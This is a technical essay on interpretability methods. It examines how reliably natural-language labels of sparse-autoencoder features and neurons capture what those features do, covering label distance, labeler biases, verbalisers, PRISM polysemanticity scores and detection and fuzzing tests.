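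The feature's snippets explain much of the difference between the two labels. The three strongest are about making money or opening a shop on Redbubble, which the narrower label describes closely. The fourth looks like a list of frequently asked questions from an online honey shop, which fits only the broader label. Lower-ranked snippets include release notes for a software bug fix and an encyclopedia-style article about an Indian bandit. These fit neither label, so both miss much of what the feature responds to.

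A text embedder would probably give the two labels substantially different embeddings because of the missing brand name and the mention of function words. But the labels summarise the same evidence at different levels of generality, so neither is a random error. A comparison with a third feature, such as one for craft fairs, could give quite different results depending on which label is in the database.

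Across features, labels based on verbal descriptions tended to describe structure, such as "truncated phrases requiring completion" and "opening delimiters", while labels based on snippets tended to name concrete things, such as currency symbols or Cyrillic verb endings.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the labels to decide which of 20 snippets activated each feature, and it also scored the labels by fuzzing, as in the SFAL study. Average scores on both tests were close to chance for all the methods. In a third test, which compared embeddings, labels were only about 0.01 to 0.02 closer to text that activated their feature than to text that didn't, and around 40% of labels were closer to the text that didn't.

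The experiment has an acknowledged flaw in how the snippets were split. The labels came from the five strongest snippets, but the tests used the sixth to the fifteenth strongest. For example, the Redbubble feature's label was about online selling, but its test snippets included ones about a bug fix and a bandit. This split penalises labels that describe only a feature's strongest activity, which is a known weakness of labels based on top snippets. The low scores could therefore reflect bad labels, an unfair test, or features with no simple description.

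A test with 20 snippets also provides little evidence about a single label. Random guessing would score between about 30% and 70% on most attempts. Van der Ben and colleagues also used about 20 snippets for this kind of test, and features' relative standing changed greatly from one draw to the next. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if only the feature affects the score and near 0 if the feature hardly matters, was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. Scores this unstable can't establish which of the two Redbubble labels is better.

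The same labeler can give the same five snippets two labels that are clearly far apart when the snippets are presented in different forms. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the Redbubble example came from a search for distant pairs. The average distance between a feature's two labels would be more useful than this extreme case.

The experiment's two main sets of labels already provide the data for a proper test, with 40 same-feature pairs and 1,560 different-feature pairs. If the labels carry enough information, a feature's label from one method should usually be closer to the other method's label for that feature than to its labels for the other 39. By chance, this would happen for 1 feature in 40. A success rate of 80% would be strong evidence for label distance even with so few features, while a rate of 10% would mean that label distance is close to useless for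 comparing features labelled by different methods.

### Two correct labels, one for the cause and one for the effect

Labels can also differ because they describe different aspects of a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish between what makes a feature fire and how the feature then affects the model's output. In their example, a feature fires on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. These facts are consistent because the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label written from the activating text would be about business competition, while one written from the output would be about war, so their embeddings could be far apart even if the labeler and the embedder made no mistakes.

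To label features by their effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods. The first, vocabulary projection, applies the model's own last step directly to the feature's decoder direction $d_j$:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_j)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before it predicts a token, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the result into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The labeler sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common, which requires no text.

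The second method, token change, runs 32 random passages through the model, then runs them again with the feature held at a high activation. The labeler receives the tokens whose scores changed the most.

Each kind of label mostly does better on the test that matches the kind of evidence it was based on. In SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, labels based on activating text passed the test of what activates the feature 56% of the time, compared with 20% for labels from vocabulary projection and 25% for labels from token change.

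To test how well a label described a feature's effect on output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature and two random others, then had a language model pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the model was right 49% of the time with labels based on activating text, 57% with labels from vocabulary projection and 55% with labels from token change. For the Llama features above, the figures were 50%, 48% and 53% respectively, too close to rank the methods.

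They then read pairs of labels for 100 Gemma features, one based on activating text and one on vocabulary projection, from labels that had passed both tests:

- In 41% of cases, the two labels were similar.
- In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label.
- In another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. One feature had an input label about political events and milestones and an output label about days, weeks and months.
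- In 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

About a third of these features had two labels about different things. With 100 features, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points, and the researchers assigned the categories by their own reading. The share might be higher among all features, because a label that passes both tests presumably captures something of both sides. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't compute the distance between the labels in each pair, so it is unclear how well an embedder would separate the four groups.

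As with vague labels, averaging over repeated labels doesn't help, because every label written from activating text leaves out the feature's effect. It would be better to keep two label distances, one between causes for finding text about a topic such as war, and one between effects for changing what the model writes. Two features could then be close on one distance and far apart on the other.

Neuronpedia's newer method writes a single label based on both kinds of evidence. With room for only a few words, the labeler may name the cause for one feature and the effect for the next, so the distance between the two labels would be between a cause and an effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried joining the separate labels end to end, and these combined labels did best on the output test. Storing the parts separately would at least allow causes to be compared with causes and effects with effects.

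### Several labels as a sign of several meanings

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes PRISM, a method that gives each feature five labels. The paper treats low similarity among the labels as evidence that the feature is polysemantic (has several unrelated meanings). The work discussed so far instead treats distance between a feature's labels as a problem.

PRISM first collects 1,000 text excerpts of 512 tokens each from the top 1% of a feature's activations. It embeds the excerpts, and k-means clustering, which groups nearby vectors together, divides them into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes one label for each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts, with the most active words marked. The embedder that PRISM used for the excerpts also compares the five labels $t_{j1}, \ldots, t_{j5}$, and the polysemanticity score is the average similarity over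 the ten possible pairs:

$$P_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{a<b} s\big(t_{ja},\, t_{jb}\big)$$

Despite its name, a high polysemanticity score means that the feature has few meanings. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM gave that neuron labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles, and classified it as highly polysemantic.

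The paper applied PRISM to about 60 units in each of four models, using neurons in two and SAE features in the other two. As a baseline for unrelated pairs, it also computed the score for sets of five labels taken at random from other units. Real sets generally scored well above this baseline. The SAE features from Gemma had the highest similarity at every depth tested. The neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had consistently low similarity, often near the baseline. By PRISM's measure, the Gemma features each have roughly one meaning and the Llama neurons have many.

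Label noise would also give low similarity scores. If Gemini had misread most of the clusters for the Llama neurons, the five labels would be unrelated errors, no more similar than random labels. The paper's accuracy test can be used to check this. For each label, a language model wrote ten texts about the described concept, and the test estimated how often such a text activated the unit more than a random control text did, with 0.5 as chance. If a unit really has five meanings, texts for all five labels should activate it more than the control texts do.

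| Units | Average label | Best of five labels | Similarity among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.65 | 0.85 | above baseline |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.52 | 0.71 | often near baseline |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.51 | 0.57 | above baseline |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.43 | 0.54 | highest |
| GPT-2 XL neurons with random labels | 0.52 | 0.65 | (the baseline) |

For the Llama neurons, the average label did no better than chance. This suggests that the labels probably differ because of noise, not because each neuron has five real meanings. The best of the five labels reached 0.71, but picking the best of five raises the score even for labels from other neurons, which reached 0.65 on GPT-2 XL. Perhaps a typical Llama neuron has one or two accurate labels and several bad ones.

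The Gemma result is also doubtful, in the opposite direction. Its labels agree with each other the most, yet texts written to fit them activated the features slightly less than the control texts did. Five vague labels would agree just as well as five accurate labels of a feature with one meaning. But the accuracy test may underestimate how accurate labels of SAE features are, because it averages activation over a whole text and an SAE feature may fire on only a few tokens.

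The strongest evidence for PRISM comes from GPT-2 XL, where the average label scored 0.65, compared with 0.52 for random labels. Many of the different labels given to the same neuron therefore do describe text that activates it.

In a small comparison with a person, one of the researchers labelled the clusters of six units without seeing the model's labels and rated how coherent each set was. According to the paper, the ratings agreed well with PRISM's scores, but six cases are very few. For one of the neurons with several apparent meanings, the researcher's labels mentioned separation and encryption, while Gemini's labels for the same clusters mentioned recollection and personal experiences. The researcher and Gemini agreed that the neuron responded to diverse things but not on what all of those things were, as both readings would predict.

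### A control that would separate the two readings

PRISM labels each cluster once, so its score can't distinguish a difference between clusters from a difference that would appear on relabelling the same cluster. The remedy is to apply the relabelling test to clusters instead of features. Take the 40 strongest excerpts in each cluster, divide them at random into two sets of 20, and have the labeler describe each set separately. That gives every cluster two labels based on different text. Then compute

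$$W_j = \frac{1}{5}\sum_a s\big(t_{ja}^{(1)},\, t_{ja}^{(2)}\big), \qquad D_j = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{a \neq b} s\big(t_{ja}^{(1)},\, t_{jb}^{(2)}\big)$$

$W_j$ is the similarity between labels within a cluster, and $D_j$ is the similarity between labels from different clusters. Suppose two features both have a $D_j$ of 0.55, so PRISM would rate them as equally polysemantic. If the first has a $W_j$ of 0.57, its labels vary almost as much within a cluster as between clusters, and its low $D_j$ is mostly noise. If the second has a $W_j$ of 0.85, its clusters reliably produce different labels. Measuring $W_j$ for the units in the paper would take about 2,400 labels, twice as many as it already produced, without repeating the clustering.

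Randomly regrouping all 1,000 excerpts would give an ambiguous result. If a feature responds to both recipes and court rulings, each random group contains both, and the labeler might mention cooking for one group and law for the next. The labels would then vary because the feature has two meanings, but the control would include this variation in its estimate of noise.

A high $W_j$ with a low $D_j$ still doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings, because PRISM clusters whole excerpts, which the embedder will tend to separate by topic. A feature that fires on the word "I" could have one cluster of travel blogs and another of product reviews. The labels might then reliably mention travel and shopping even though the feature responds to neither. Marking the active words should help the labeler avoid this, but it may not always be enough. A further check is to write travel and shopping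 texts without the word "I". If the feature doesn't fire on either, it has one meaning and the labels describe the surrounding text.

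## Tests of the labeler's own habits

To find a mistake that the labeler makes every time, researchers have to change the labeler and see what else changes, because relabeling with the same labeler repeats the mistake.

Three kinds of labeler habit affect the distance between labels. Stock phrasing, such as opening every label with "references to", makes all labels more alike, including those of unrelated features. A labeler may also favor some aspects of a feature over others, as the crowd workers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* did when they named topics and overlooked plural nouns. If a labeler favors topics, features that share only a topic look too close together, and features that share only their grammar look too far apart. A labeler can also use prior knowledge to fill in what the evidence doesn't show, for example by naming a particular king in the label of a feature for Korean history.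 This habit is the hardest to correct because it can shift a single label in any direction.

### Swapping the labeler

The simplest test is to give two labelers the same snippets. When van der Ben and colleagues did this with Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, the two models' labels were further apart than paraphrases of one label. The extra distance could come from phrasing or from content, and the cosine doesn't distinguish the two.

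Their label scores help to separate the two. In the detection test, a language model reads a label and predicts which snippets activate the feature. Gemini Flash took this test with both sets of labels, and a feature that was easy to detect from one labeler's label was usually easy to detect from the other's. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Apertus, not far below the values for paraphrases (0.82 and 0.93).

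Detection is an easy test, though, because the snippets to reject are random, so a broad label can pass as easily as a precise one. In simulation, where the model must predict the activation on every token, the correlation between labelers fell to 0.57 for Pythia and 0.44 for Apertus, while with paraphrases it stayed at 0.86 and 0.93. The two labelers therefore produce labels that differ in content as well as phrasing, at least in details that matter for predicting activations on individual tokens.

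Label quality also varies between labelers. *SAEExplainer* compared Neuronpedia labels from three labelers on two layers in each of three models. It scored the labels by generative accuracy, a percentage measuring how reliably texts written to fit a label activate the feature.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer | 21 | 39 | 40 |
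| Gemma 2 9B, second layer | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer | 34 | 54 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer | 28 | 47 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer | 16 | 19 | 19 |

On the two smaller models, the newer labelers beat GPT-4o mini by about 18 to 22 points. On Gemma 2 27B, the differences were much smaller, and GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini in one layer. The labels may also differ in the prompts and evidence behind them, so the labeler might not explain the whole difference. *FADE* (2025) likewise found that stronger labelers write better labels. In its tests, Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as GPT-4o mini, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model often failed to follow the required format.

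These differences matter for anyone who takes labels from a database. The map in ConceptViz, for instance, uses labels written by GPT-4o mini, and a map of the same features with GPT-5's labels could look rather different. Even GPT-5 and Claude, which have similar scores, might produce different maps.

No published study seems to test directly whether swapping the labeler changes the distances between features. The test would be easy to run on existing labels. Even 100 features labeled by both labelers give 4,950 pairs, and the correlation between the two sets of distances would show how much the overall arrangement of the features depends on the labeler.

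### Labelers that read activation vectors

Some labelers receive no snippets at all, which makes their habits easier to see. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor $R$ turns that text back into a vector. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

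$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(V(h)) \big\rVert^2$$

The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt in which the activation vector replaces one token. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely approximate the original vector. For Gemma 3 27B, this raised the reconstruction's share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

This objective does not require the text to be readable, and in some early runs it became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict how a text continues, and to make the last one about the very end of the text. The verbalisers kept the style of these summaries throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries also introduce unknown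 biases, which they did not study carefully.

Researchers measured how often the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 adds details that aren't in the text. They ran it on ordinary text and had another model check each claim against the passage. The verbaliser made false claims at a substantial rate, and further training hardly changed this. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specifics. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

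In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbaliser the decoder direction of an SAE feature instead of an activation vector. This produced reasonable explanations for some features, though Lin and Chanin could not say why it works. They suggest that the method avoids the subjective choices in ordinary labelling, such as how to word the prompt and which snippets to show.

This advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Claude's summaries also reflect a particular prompt and choice of text, and that influence is harder to notice once the verbaliser has been trained on the summaries. A decoder direction also has no source passage or neighbouring tokens, so neither check on false claims can be used.

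### The same features through two verbalisers

A small 2026 experiment compared explanations from two verbalisers released by Anthropic, one for layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B and one for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. Both explained the same 45 SAE features from the Qwen layer, chosen to cover varied subjects such as war, music, cooking and medicine. Qwen's verbaliser could take the features' decoder directions unchanged, but the experimenter had to translate them into Gemma's activation space before using Gemma's verbaliser.

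The experimenter ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences through both models and averaged each model's activation vectors over each sentence, setting aside 20% of the sentences for testing. Ridge regression then found a matrix $W$ that predicts Gemma's vector $y_i$ for a sentence from Qwen's vector $x_i$:

$$\min_W \;\sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term, with $\lambda = 100$, keeps the entries of $W$ small. Multiplying a decoder direction $d_j$ by $W$ gives the direction that Gemma's verbaliser explains.

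On the test sentences, the predicted and actual vectors had a cosine of 0.868. A map that always predicted the average vector might also score well, because activation vectors in one layer cluster around an average direction. Qwen's vectors have 3,584 entries and only about 800 sentences went into the fit, so $W$ discards any part of a decoder direction that lies outside the space those sentences span. Averaging over a sentence also preserves its topic better than its grammar or individual words. The map could therefore favour topics before the labeler starts.

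The experimenter embedded all the explanations and computed what the write-up calls feature-specific lift. Let $t_j^G$ and $t_j^Q$ be the explanations of feature $j$ by Gemma's and Qwen's verbalisers, and let $s$ be label similarity. Then

$$\text{lift}_j = s\big(t_j^G,\,t_j^Q\big) - \frac{1}{44}\sum_{k \neq j} s\big(t_j^G,\,t_k^Q\big)$$

The first term compares two explanations of the same feature. The second is the average similarity between Gemma's explanation of that feature and Qwen's explanations of the other 44. The explanations share a format, which raises both terms about equally, so its effect largely cancels out. The average lift across features equals the gap between same-feature and different-feature similarity in a relabelling test.

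The average lift was 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.118 to 0.207. A variant called background washout raised it to 0.209, with an interval from 0.161 to 0.257. In this variant, the experimenter averaged Gemma's activation vectors at the last token of 100 sentences in several languages and mixed the average into each translated direction to make the direction more like an ordinary activation vector. Both intervals are well above zero, so Gemma's explanations carry information about Qwen's features. The advantage of washout is less certain because the intervals overlap. Comparing the two lifts feature by feature would be a better test of it.

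The published summary and the draft summary describe the experiment's control differently. In the published summary, the control is a set of explanations of random directions, while in the summary of the draft, *sae it out loud cross model feature labeling with nla*, it involves random features. Both versions define lift using the other features' explanations, and neither lists random directions among its conditions, so the definition is probably right and the published summary wrong. The difference matters because explanations of random directions would be easier to beat, since an explanation could do so simply by being about a recognisable subject.

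### What the lift leaves open

According to the write-up, Gemma's explanation of a feature is much closer to Qwen's explanation of the same feature than to any other. The average lift doesn't establish this, because it subtracts the average similarity to the other features, not the highest. In the earlier invented example of dogs, pets and brackets, the pets feature has a lift of 0.16 even though its first label is closest to a label for dogs. A direct test would count how many of the 45 Gemma explanations have Qwen's explanation of the same feature as their nearest match.

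The lifts also vary widely around the average from feature to feature. The width of the intervals implies a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the lifts are roughly normally distributed, about one feature in seven had a lift of zero or less without washout, and about one in ten with it.

The comparison was fairly easy because the features covered subjects as varied as war and cooking, so an explanation can have a high lift just by getting the general subject right. Testing 45 cooking features instead would show whether the two verbalisers also agree on the finer distinctions needed to find near-duplicates.

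### The mushroom feature

For a feature that Neuronpedia labels "food and recipes", Qwen's verbaliser wrote about food in general, but Gemma's wrote about mushrooms, with and without washout. The experimenter presents this as a quirk of mapping one model's feature space onto another's.

*sae it out loud cross model feature labeling with nla* also shows mushrooms in both of Gemma's full explanations of a second feature, labelled "food preparation", for which Qwen's verbaliser had mentioned carrots. The map may turn food directions towards Gemma's representation of mushrooms, or Gemma's verbaliser may tend to use mushrooms as its example of food. Giving the verbaliser food features from Gemma's own SAE would help to decide between these causes, since no map would be involved. If mushrooms still appeared often, the verbaliser would be the likely cause.

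Whatever the cause, the error would distort label distance. A general food feature from Qwen would appear too close to a real mushroom feature and too far from a bread feature. The food feature could still have a positive lift because mushrooms are closer to food than to war or religion.

The same explanations show clear stock phrasing. The draft prints Gemma's explanations of four features (one for weather, two for food and one for fashion). All four describe the final token as "e.g." without washout, and none does with it. A decoder direction has no final token, so the paragraph describing one is left over from the verbaliser's training. Washout seems to change this paragraph's content without removing the paragraph.

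Gemma's plain explanation of the weather feature also begins by describing an article about a celebrity. Its explanation of the fashion feature mentions celebrities too, though they are more relevant there. A stray detail like this can make two unrelated features look more similar, and the subtraction in the lift doesn't fully remove the effect because the detail appears in only some explanations.

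Four chosen examples can't show how common such habits are. Explanations of random directions could show this, because a random direction has no intended meaning, so any subject that kept recurring would probably come from the verbaliser. The control in the published summary would therefore have been worth running as an extra condition.

### One labeler for features from several models

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test across models. It trained Gemma 3 27B to write short labels directly from the decoder directions of an SAE at layer 16, using 48,000 Neuronpedia labels as examples. It then fitted linear maps from the smaller Gemma 3 1B and 4B to this layer, so that one labeler could describe features from all three models. The maps were fitted on individual tokens, which should preserve more detail than the sentence averages used in the Qwen experiment.

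A judge model decided whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's label for the same feature. Each percentage in the table comes from 1,000 features the labeler had not seen in training. The last column shows results for a separate labeler trained on each smaller model's own features.

| Features from | Gemma 3 27B as labeler | Smaller model as its own labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | |
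| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 18% | 18% |

Before training, Gemma 3 27B agreed with Neuronpedia on only 1.6% of its own features, so the training had a large effect. A judgement of whether two labels agree should be less sensitive to shared phrasing than cosine similarity is. Using one labeler for every model gives all the labels the same style, which is useful for label distance, but more than four in five of the labels for Gemma 3 1B disagreed with the reference label, and errors on that scale could easily outweigh the benefit.

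The agreement figures may overstate or understate the labeler's accuracy. Meng and colleagues tested only features whose Neuronpedia labels had passed a quality filter, so agreement would probably be lower for features in general. But some of the disagreements may be errors in the Neuronpedia labels, which nobody had verified. The labeler had also learned from labels of the same kind, so some of the agreement could come from copying Neuronpedia's habits.

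In a few disagreements, Neuronpedia's label describes a concept, while the new labeler's repeats the word the feature fires on. One feature consistently fires most strongly on "forever". Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the new labeler wrote "forever". Another feature fires on "lively", which Neuronpedia describes as "energetic social activities and atmospheres" and the new labeler as "lively atmosphere". With concept labels, the "forever" feature would probably look similar to a feature for "permanent", even if each fires on only one word. Meng and colleagues selected these cases, so it is unclear how often the two labelers differ in this way.

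Meng and colleagues also reversed some decoder directions before labelling them. Reversing two features, labelled "lessons learned" and "lessons", gave "lesson plan" both times, even though their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.09. They take such cases as a sign that the labeler responds to how meaning changes with a direction's sign. But SAE features don't have negative activations, so a reversed direction has no meaning of its own in the SAE. The labels could equally come from a labeler that writes something plausible about a familiar subject whatever vector it receives. Labels for random directions would also help test this.

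### Corrections and their limits

Stock phrasing is the easiest habit to correct. Subtracting the average embedding of a labeler's labels from the embedding of each label corrects for it. But when there are several labelers, their averages must come from similar sets of features. If one labeler described only features for computer code, its average would include the subject of code as well as the labeler's style, and subtracting it would remove real content.

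Ranking a feature's neighbours instead of using the raw cosines also avoids the problem, as long as one labeler wrote all the labels. If several labelers did, an unrelated feature can rank above a related one just because it has the same labeler as the feature being compared. Ranks also don't show how close the nearest neighbour is.

Another option is to delete the stock phrases before embedding the labels. Lin and Chanin did something similar when they scored ordinary labels by their similarity to a verbaliser's explanation. They judged informally that the scores worked slightly better when they embedded only the explanation's last paragraph, which is about the token, and left out the earlier ones, which are about the wider context. Leaving those out removes repeated phrasing but favours single words. For example, a feature for the format of a recipe might lose the only part of its explanation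 that describes it.

Using several labelers helps only if they don't share the same bias, and labelers with different names may have learned from the same source. The verbalisers for Qwen and Gemma write in a similar format, presumably because both learned from Claude's summaries. The labelers in *SAEVerbalizer* and *SAEExplainer* both learned from Neuronpedia's labels. Averaging labels from models that share a source could preserve the habits they learned from it and make those habits look like a consensus.

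None of these corrections reliably removes details that the labeler adds from prior knowledge. If a label mentions mushrooms, no adjustment to its embedding can show whether the feature is related to them. That requires testing the feature itself, for instance by running recipes with and without mushrooms through Qwen and checking whether the feature fires equally on both.

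## Tests of whether labels are specific enough

Vague labels are harder to catch than invented details because they can be true. For example, the label "the word 'stop'" is accurate for a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but it is just as accurate for a feature that fires on "stop" in "bus stop". Researchers usually check a label by testing how well it predicts where its feature fires. Whether this test catches vagueness depends mostly on the negative examples, which are texts where the feature does not fire.

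### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. In detection, a language model called the scorer reads the label and five snippets, and answers 1 or 0 for each. In their main comparisons, each feature had 100 activating snippets, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 random snippets on which it did not fire. The score is the balanced accuracy:

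$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of activating snippets accepted} + \text{share of other snippets rejected}\big)$$

When each label was based on 40 snippets, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for labels that belonged to other features or were otherwise random. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

In fuzzing, every snippet activates the feature, but some have the wrong words marked. The scorer decides whether the marked words fit the label. This tests whether the label identifies the right words and not just the right kind of passage. The median fuzzing score was 0.76. In its first account of the method, EleutherAI reported that the scorer was very bad at rejecting wrongly marked snippets, even though the wrong words were chosen at random.

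The scorer's prompt includes a worked example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the correct answer, a snippet about the tight end Rob Gronkowski matches the label and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* does not. The label "sport" would lead to the same two judgments.

The worked example is also loose because its model answer accepts a snippet about a tackle and a guard, neither of whom is a tight end, while rejecting one about a defensive end. A scorer that learns from this example may accept anything about football positions, so even a precise label could be tested as if it were vague.

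### Random negatives and near neighbours

EleutherAI used the "stop" feature to illustrate two kinds of error. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers all the text that activates the feature (high recall) but also much other text (low precision). The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses every "won't stop".

Suppose that 60 of the 100 activating snippets contain "don't stop" and 40 contain "won't stop". If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, 100 random snippets of 32 tokens will contain it about a third of a time on average, so assume that none does. For comparison, take 100 harder negatives from features that fire on "stop" in other settings, such as "bus stop". A scorer that follows each label exactly would get these results:

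| Label | Random negatives | Near-neighbour negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The broad label scores as well as the exact one and better than the narrow one when the negatives are random, but no better than chance when they are near neighbours. Fuzzing doesn't reveal the problem either, because the wrongly marked words in an activating snippet rarely include another "stop". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* likewise notes that scoring depends too much on recall, so broad labels can score well even when inaccurate.

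In a harder test, EleutherAI found the ten features with decoder directions most similar to each feature's and used the snippets that most activated those neighbours as negatives. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance, then rose again as the researchers took negatives from more distant neighbours.

The researchers put this result in an appendix because some of the supposed negatives were actually positives. Features with similar decoder directions often fire on the same text, and the researchers did not remove snippets that activated both features. A scorer that accepted those snippets was therefore correct.

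To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the scorer is right 80% of the time on both kinds of snippet, and a fraction $c$ of the negatives really activate the feature. The measured balanced accuracy is then $0.8 - 0.3c$. It falls to 0.65 if half the negatives are mislabelled, and to 0.5 only if all of them are. Co-occurrence could therefore explain much of the drop, but probably not all of it.

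A label can also fail this test even if the labeler made no mistake. *DECODE* (2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide one concept between them without a clear boundary. No short phrase would distinguish the two, so their labels should be close, although neither feature could replace the other.

### One label for a hundred features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often features share a label word for word. The count covered 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that an expert had labelled for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. These had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "Plural nouns" applied to 101 features.

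McCann also expressed this in bits. Picking out one feature among 722 takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. On average, the label supplies 6.65 of them and leaves 2.85, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

The 101 features labeled "plural nouns" form 5,050 pairs, and each pair has a label distance of exactly 0 with any embedder. The expert's notes show that some of these features differ. One is active in algebra, another in scientific text and code, and others predict "are" or "were". Including the notes when computing label distance would give at least some of these pairs a nonzero distance.

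Not all of the shared labels are failures. The 101 features come from 18 layers and two models. McCann argues that features in different layers can't be the same feature. They are different parts of the network, but they can still respond to the same thing, and anyone who uses label distance to match features across layers wants such pairs to have a distance of 0. The collection also seems to concentrate on grammatical number, since its most common labels are mostly about singular and plural words. A random sample of features would probably share labels less often.

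McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as badly, but he didn't test any. Automated labelers typically write longer labels than the expert's, which average three words, so exact repeats should be rarer. But the embeddings of two labels that paraphrase each other would still be close together, so the problem would remain and be harder to notice.

His proposed remedy is a better version of the near-neighbour test. For a feature $f$, take the $k$ features whose firing overlaps most with its own. For each such neighbour $g$, sample a text $t^+$ on which only $f$ fires and a text $t^-$ on which only $g$ fires. Then compute

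$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big)$$

where $J(t)$ is the scorer's estimate, from $f$'s label alone, of how likely $f$ is to fire on $t$. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. Because only one feature fires on each text, co-occurrence can't distort the result.

Choosing neighbours by their firing patterns is probably also better than choosing them by decoder direction. The features for "the" and "whose", for instance, have similar decoder directions but would make easy negatives for each other. McCann estimates that the test would cost about 32 times as much as ordinary detection, and has not run it.

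### How the choice of snippets makes labels narrow or vague

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues labelled the same features from different samples of activating text. Both kinds of error appeared, sometimes for features in the same SAE.

One feature fires on "buffer", but also on "buff", "buffet" and the name Buffy. The labeler described only the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when it was given the feature's strongest activations. Given a random sample of all the feature's activations, it also mentioned enthusiasts and the Buffy television series. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing, compared with 0.74 and 0.80 for the narrower one.

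For a second feature, the same switch from the strongest snippets to a random sample made the label worse. The label based on the strongest snippets was about food, leftovers and eating, and it scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. The label based on the random sample was about words near prepositions, articles and terms for possession or quantity, and it scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. The labeler apparently missed the pattern among the weak activations and described what almost any English sentence contains.

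Over all the features tested, the choice made little difference to the typical score:

| Snippets shown to the labeler | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random activations | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each range of strength | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

These medians differ by much less than the scores of individual features do, since the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from about 0.68 to 0.86. The comparison also favours labels written from broad samples, because both those samples and the test snippets cover the full range of activation strengths.

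The last column, embedding scoring, shows the opposite pattern, with labels from the strongest activations doing slightly better. In this test, a good label's embedding should be closer to those of the activating snippets than to those of the rest. An embedder may handle one clear concept better than a list of loosely related ones, which would also matter for label distance, but a gap of 0.02 to 0.04 is weak evidence for this.

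When a label is too narrow, label distance reflects only part of the feature's behaviour. The "buffer" feature fires on both protective barriers and Buffy, but its label would place it close to a feature for protective barriers and far from one for Buffy.

Vague labels usually make features look too similar, as in the four-part model. But the food feature shows that vagueness can also make related features look too different. Its label about prepositions would be close to the labels of other badly described features and far from an accurate label for a feature about restaurants. Someone searching for groups of similar features might therefore find a large cluster labeled as grammatical, even though many of its features have nothing to do with grammar.

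*SAEExplainer* contains a similar case. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Sentences written to fit the label did not activate the feature.

### FADE's four measures

Writing new text from a label is a useful complement to detection because it doesn't need a set of negatives that resemble the feature's own text. If the label is "the word 'stop'", a language model will write some sentences about bus stops, and the feature won't fire on them. *FADE* combines this idea with three other measures, each of which can fail separately:

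- **Clarity** compares activations on texts written to fit the label with activations on random natural text.
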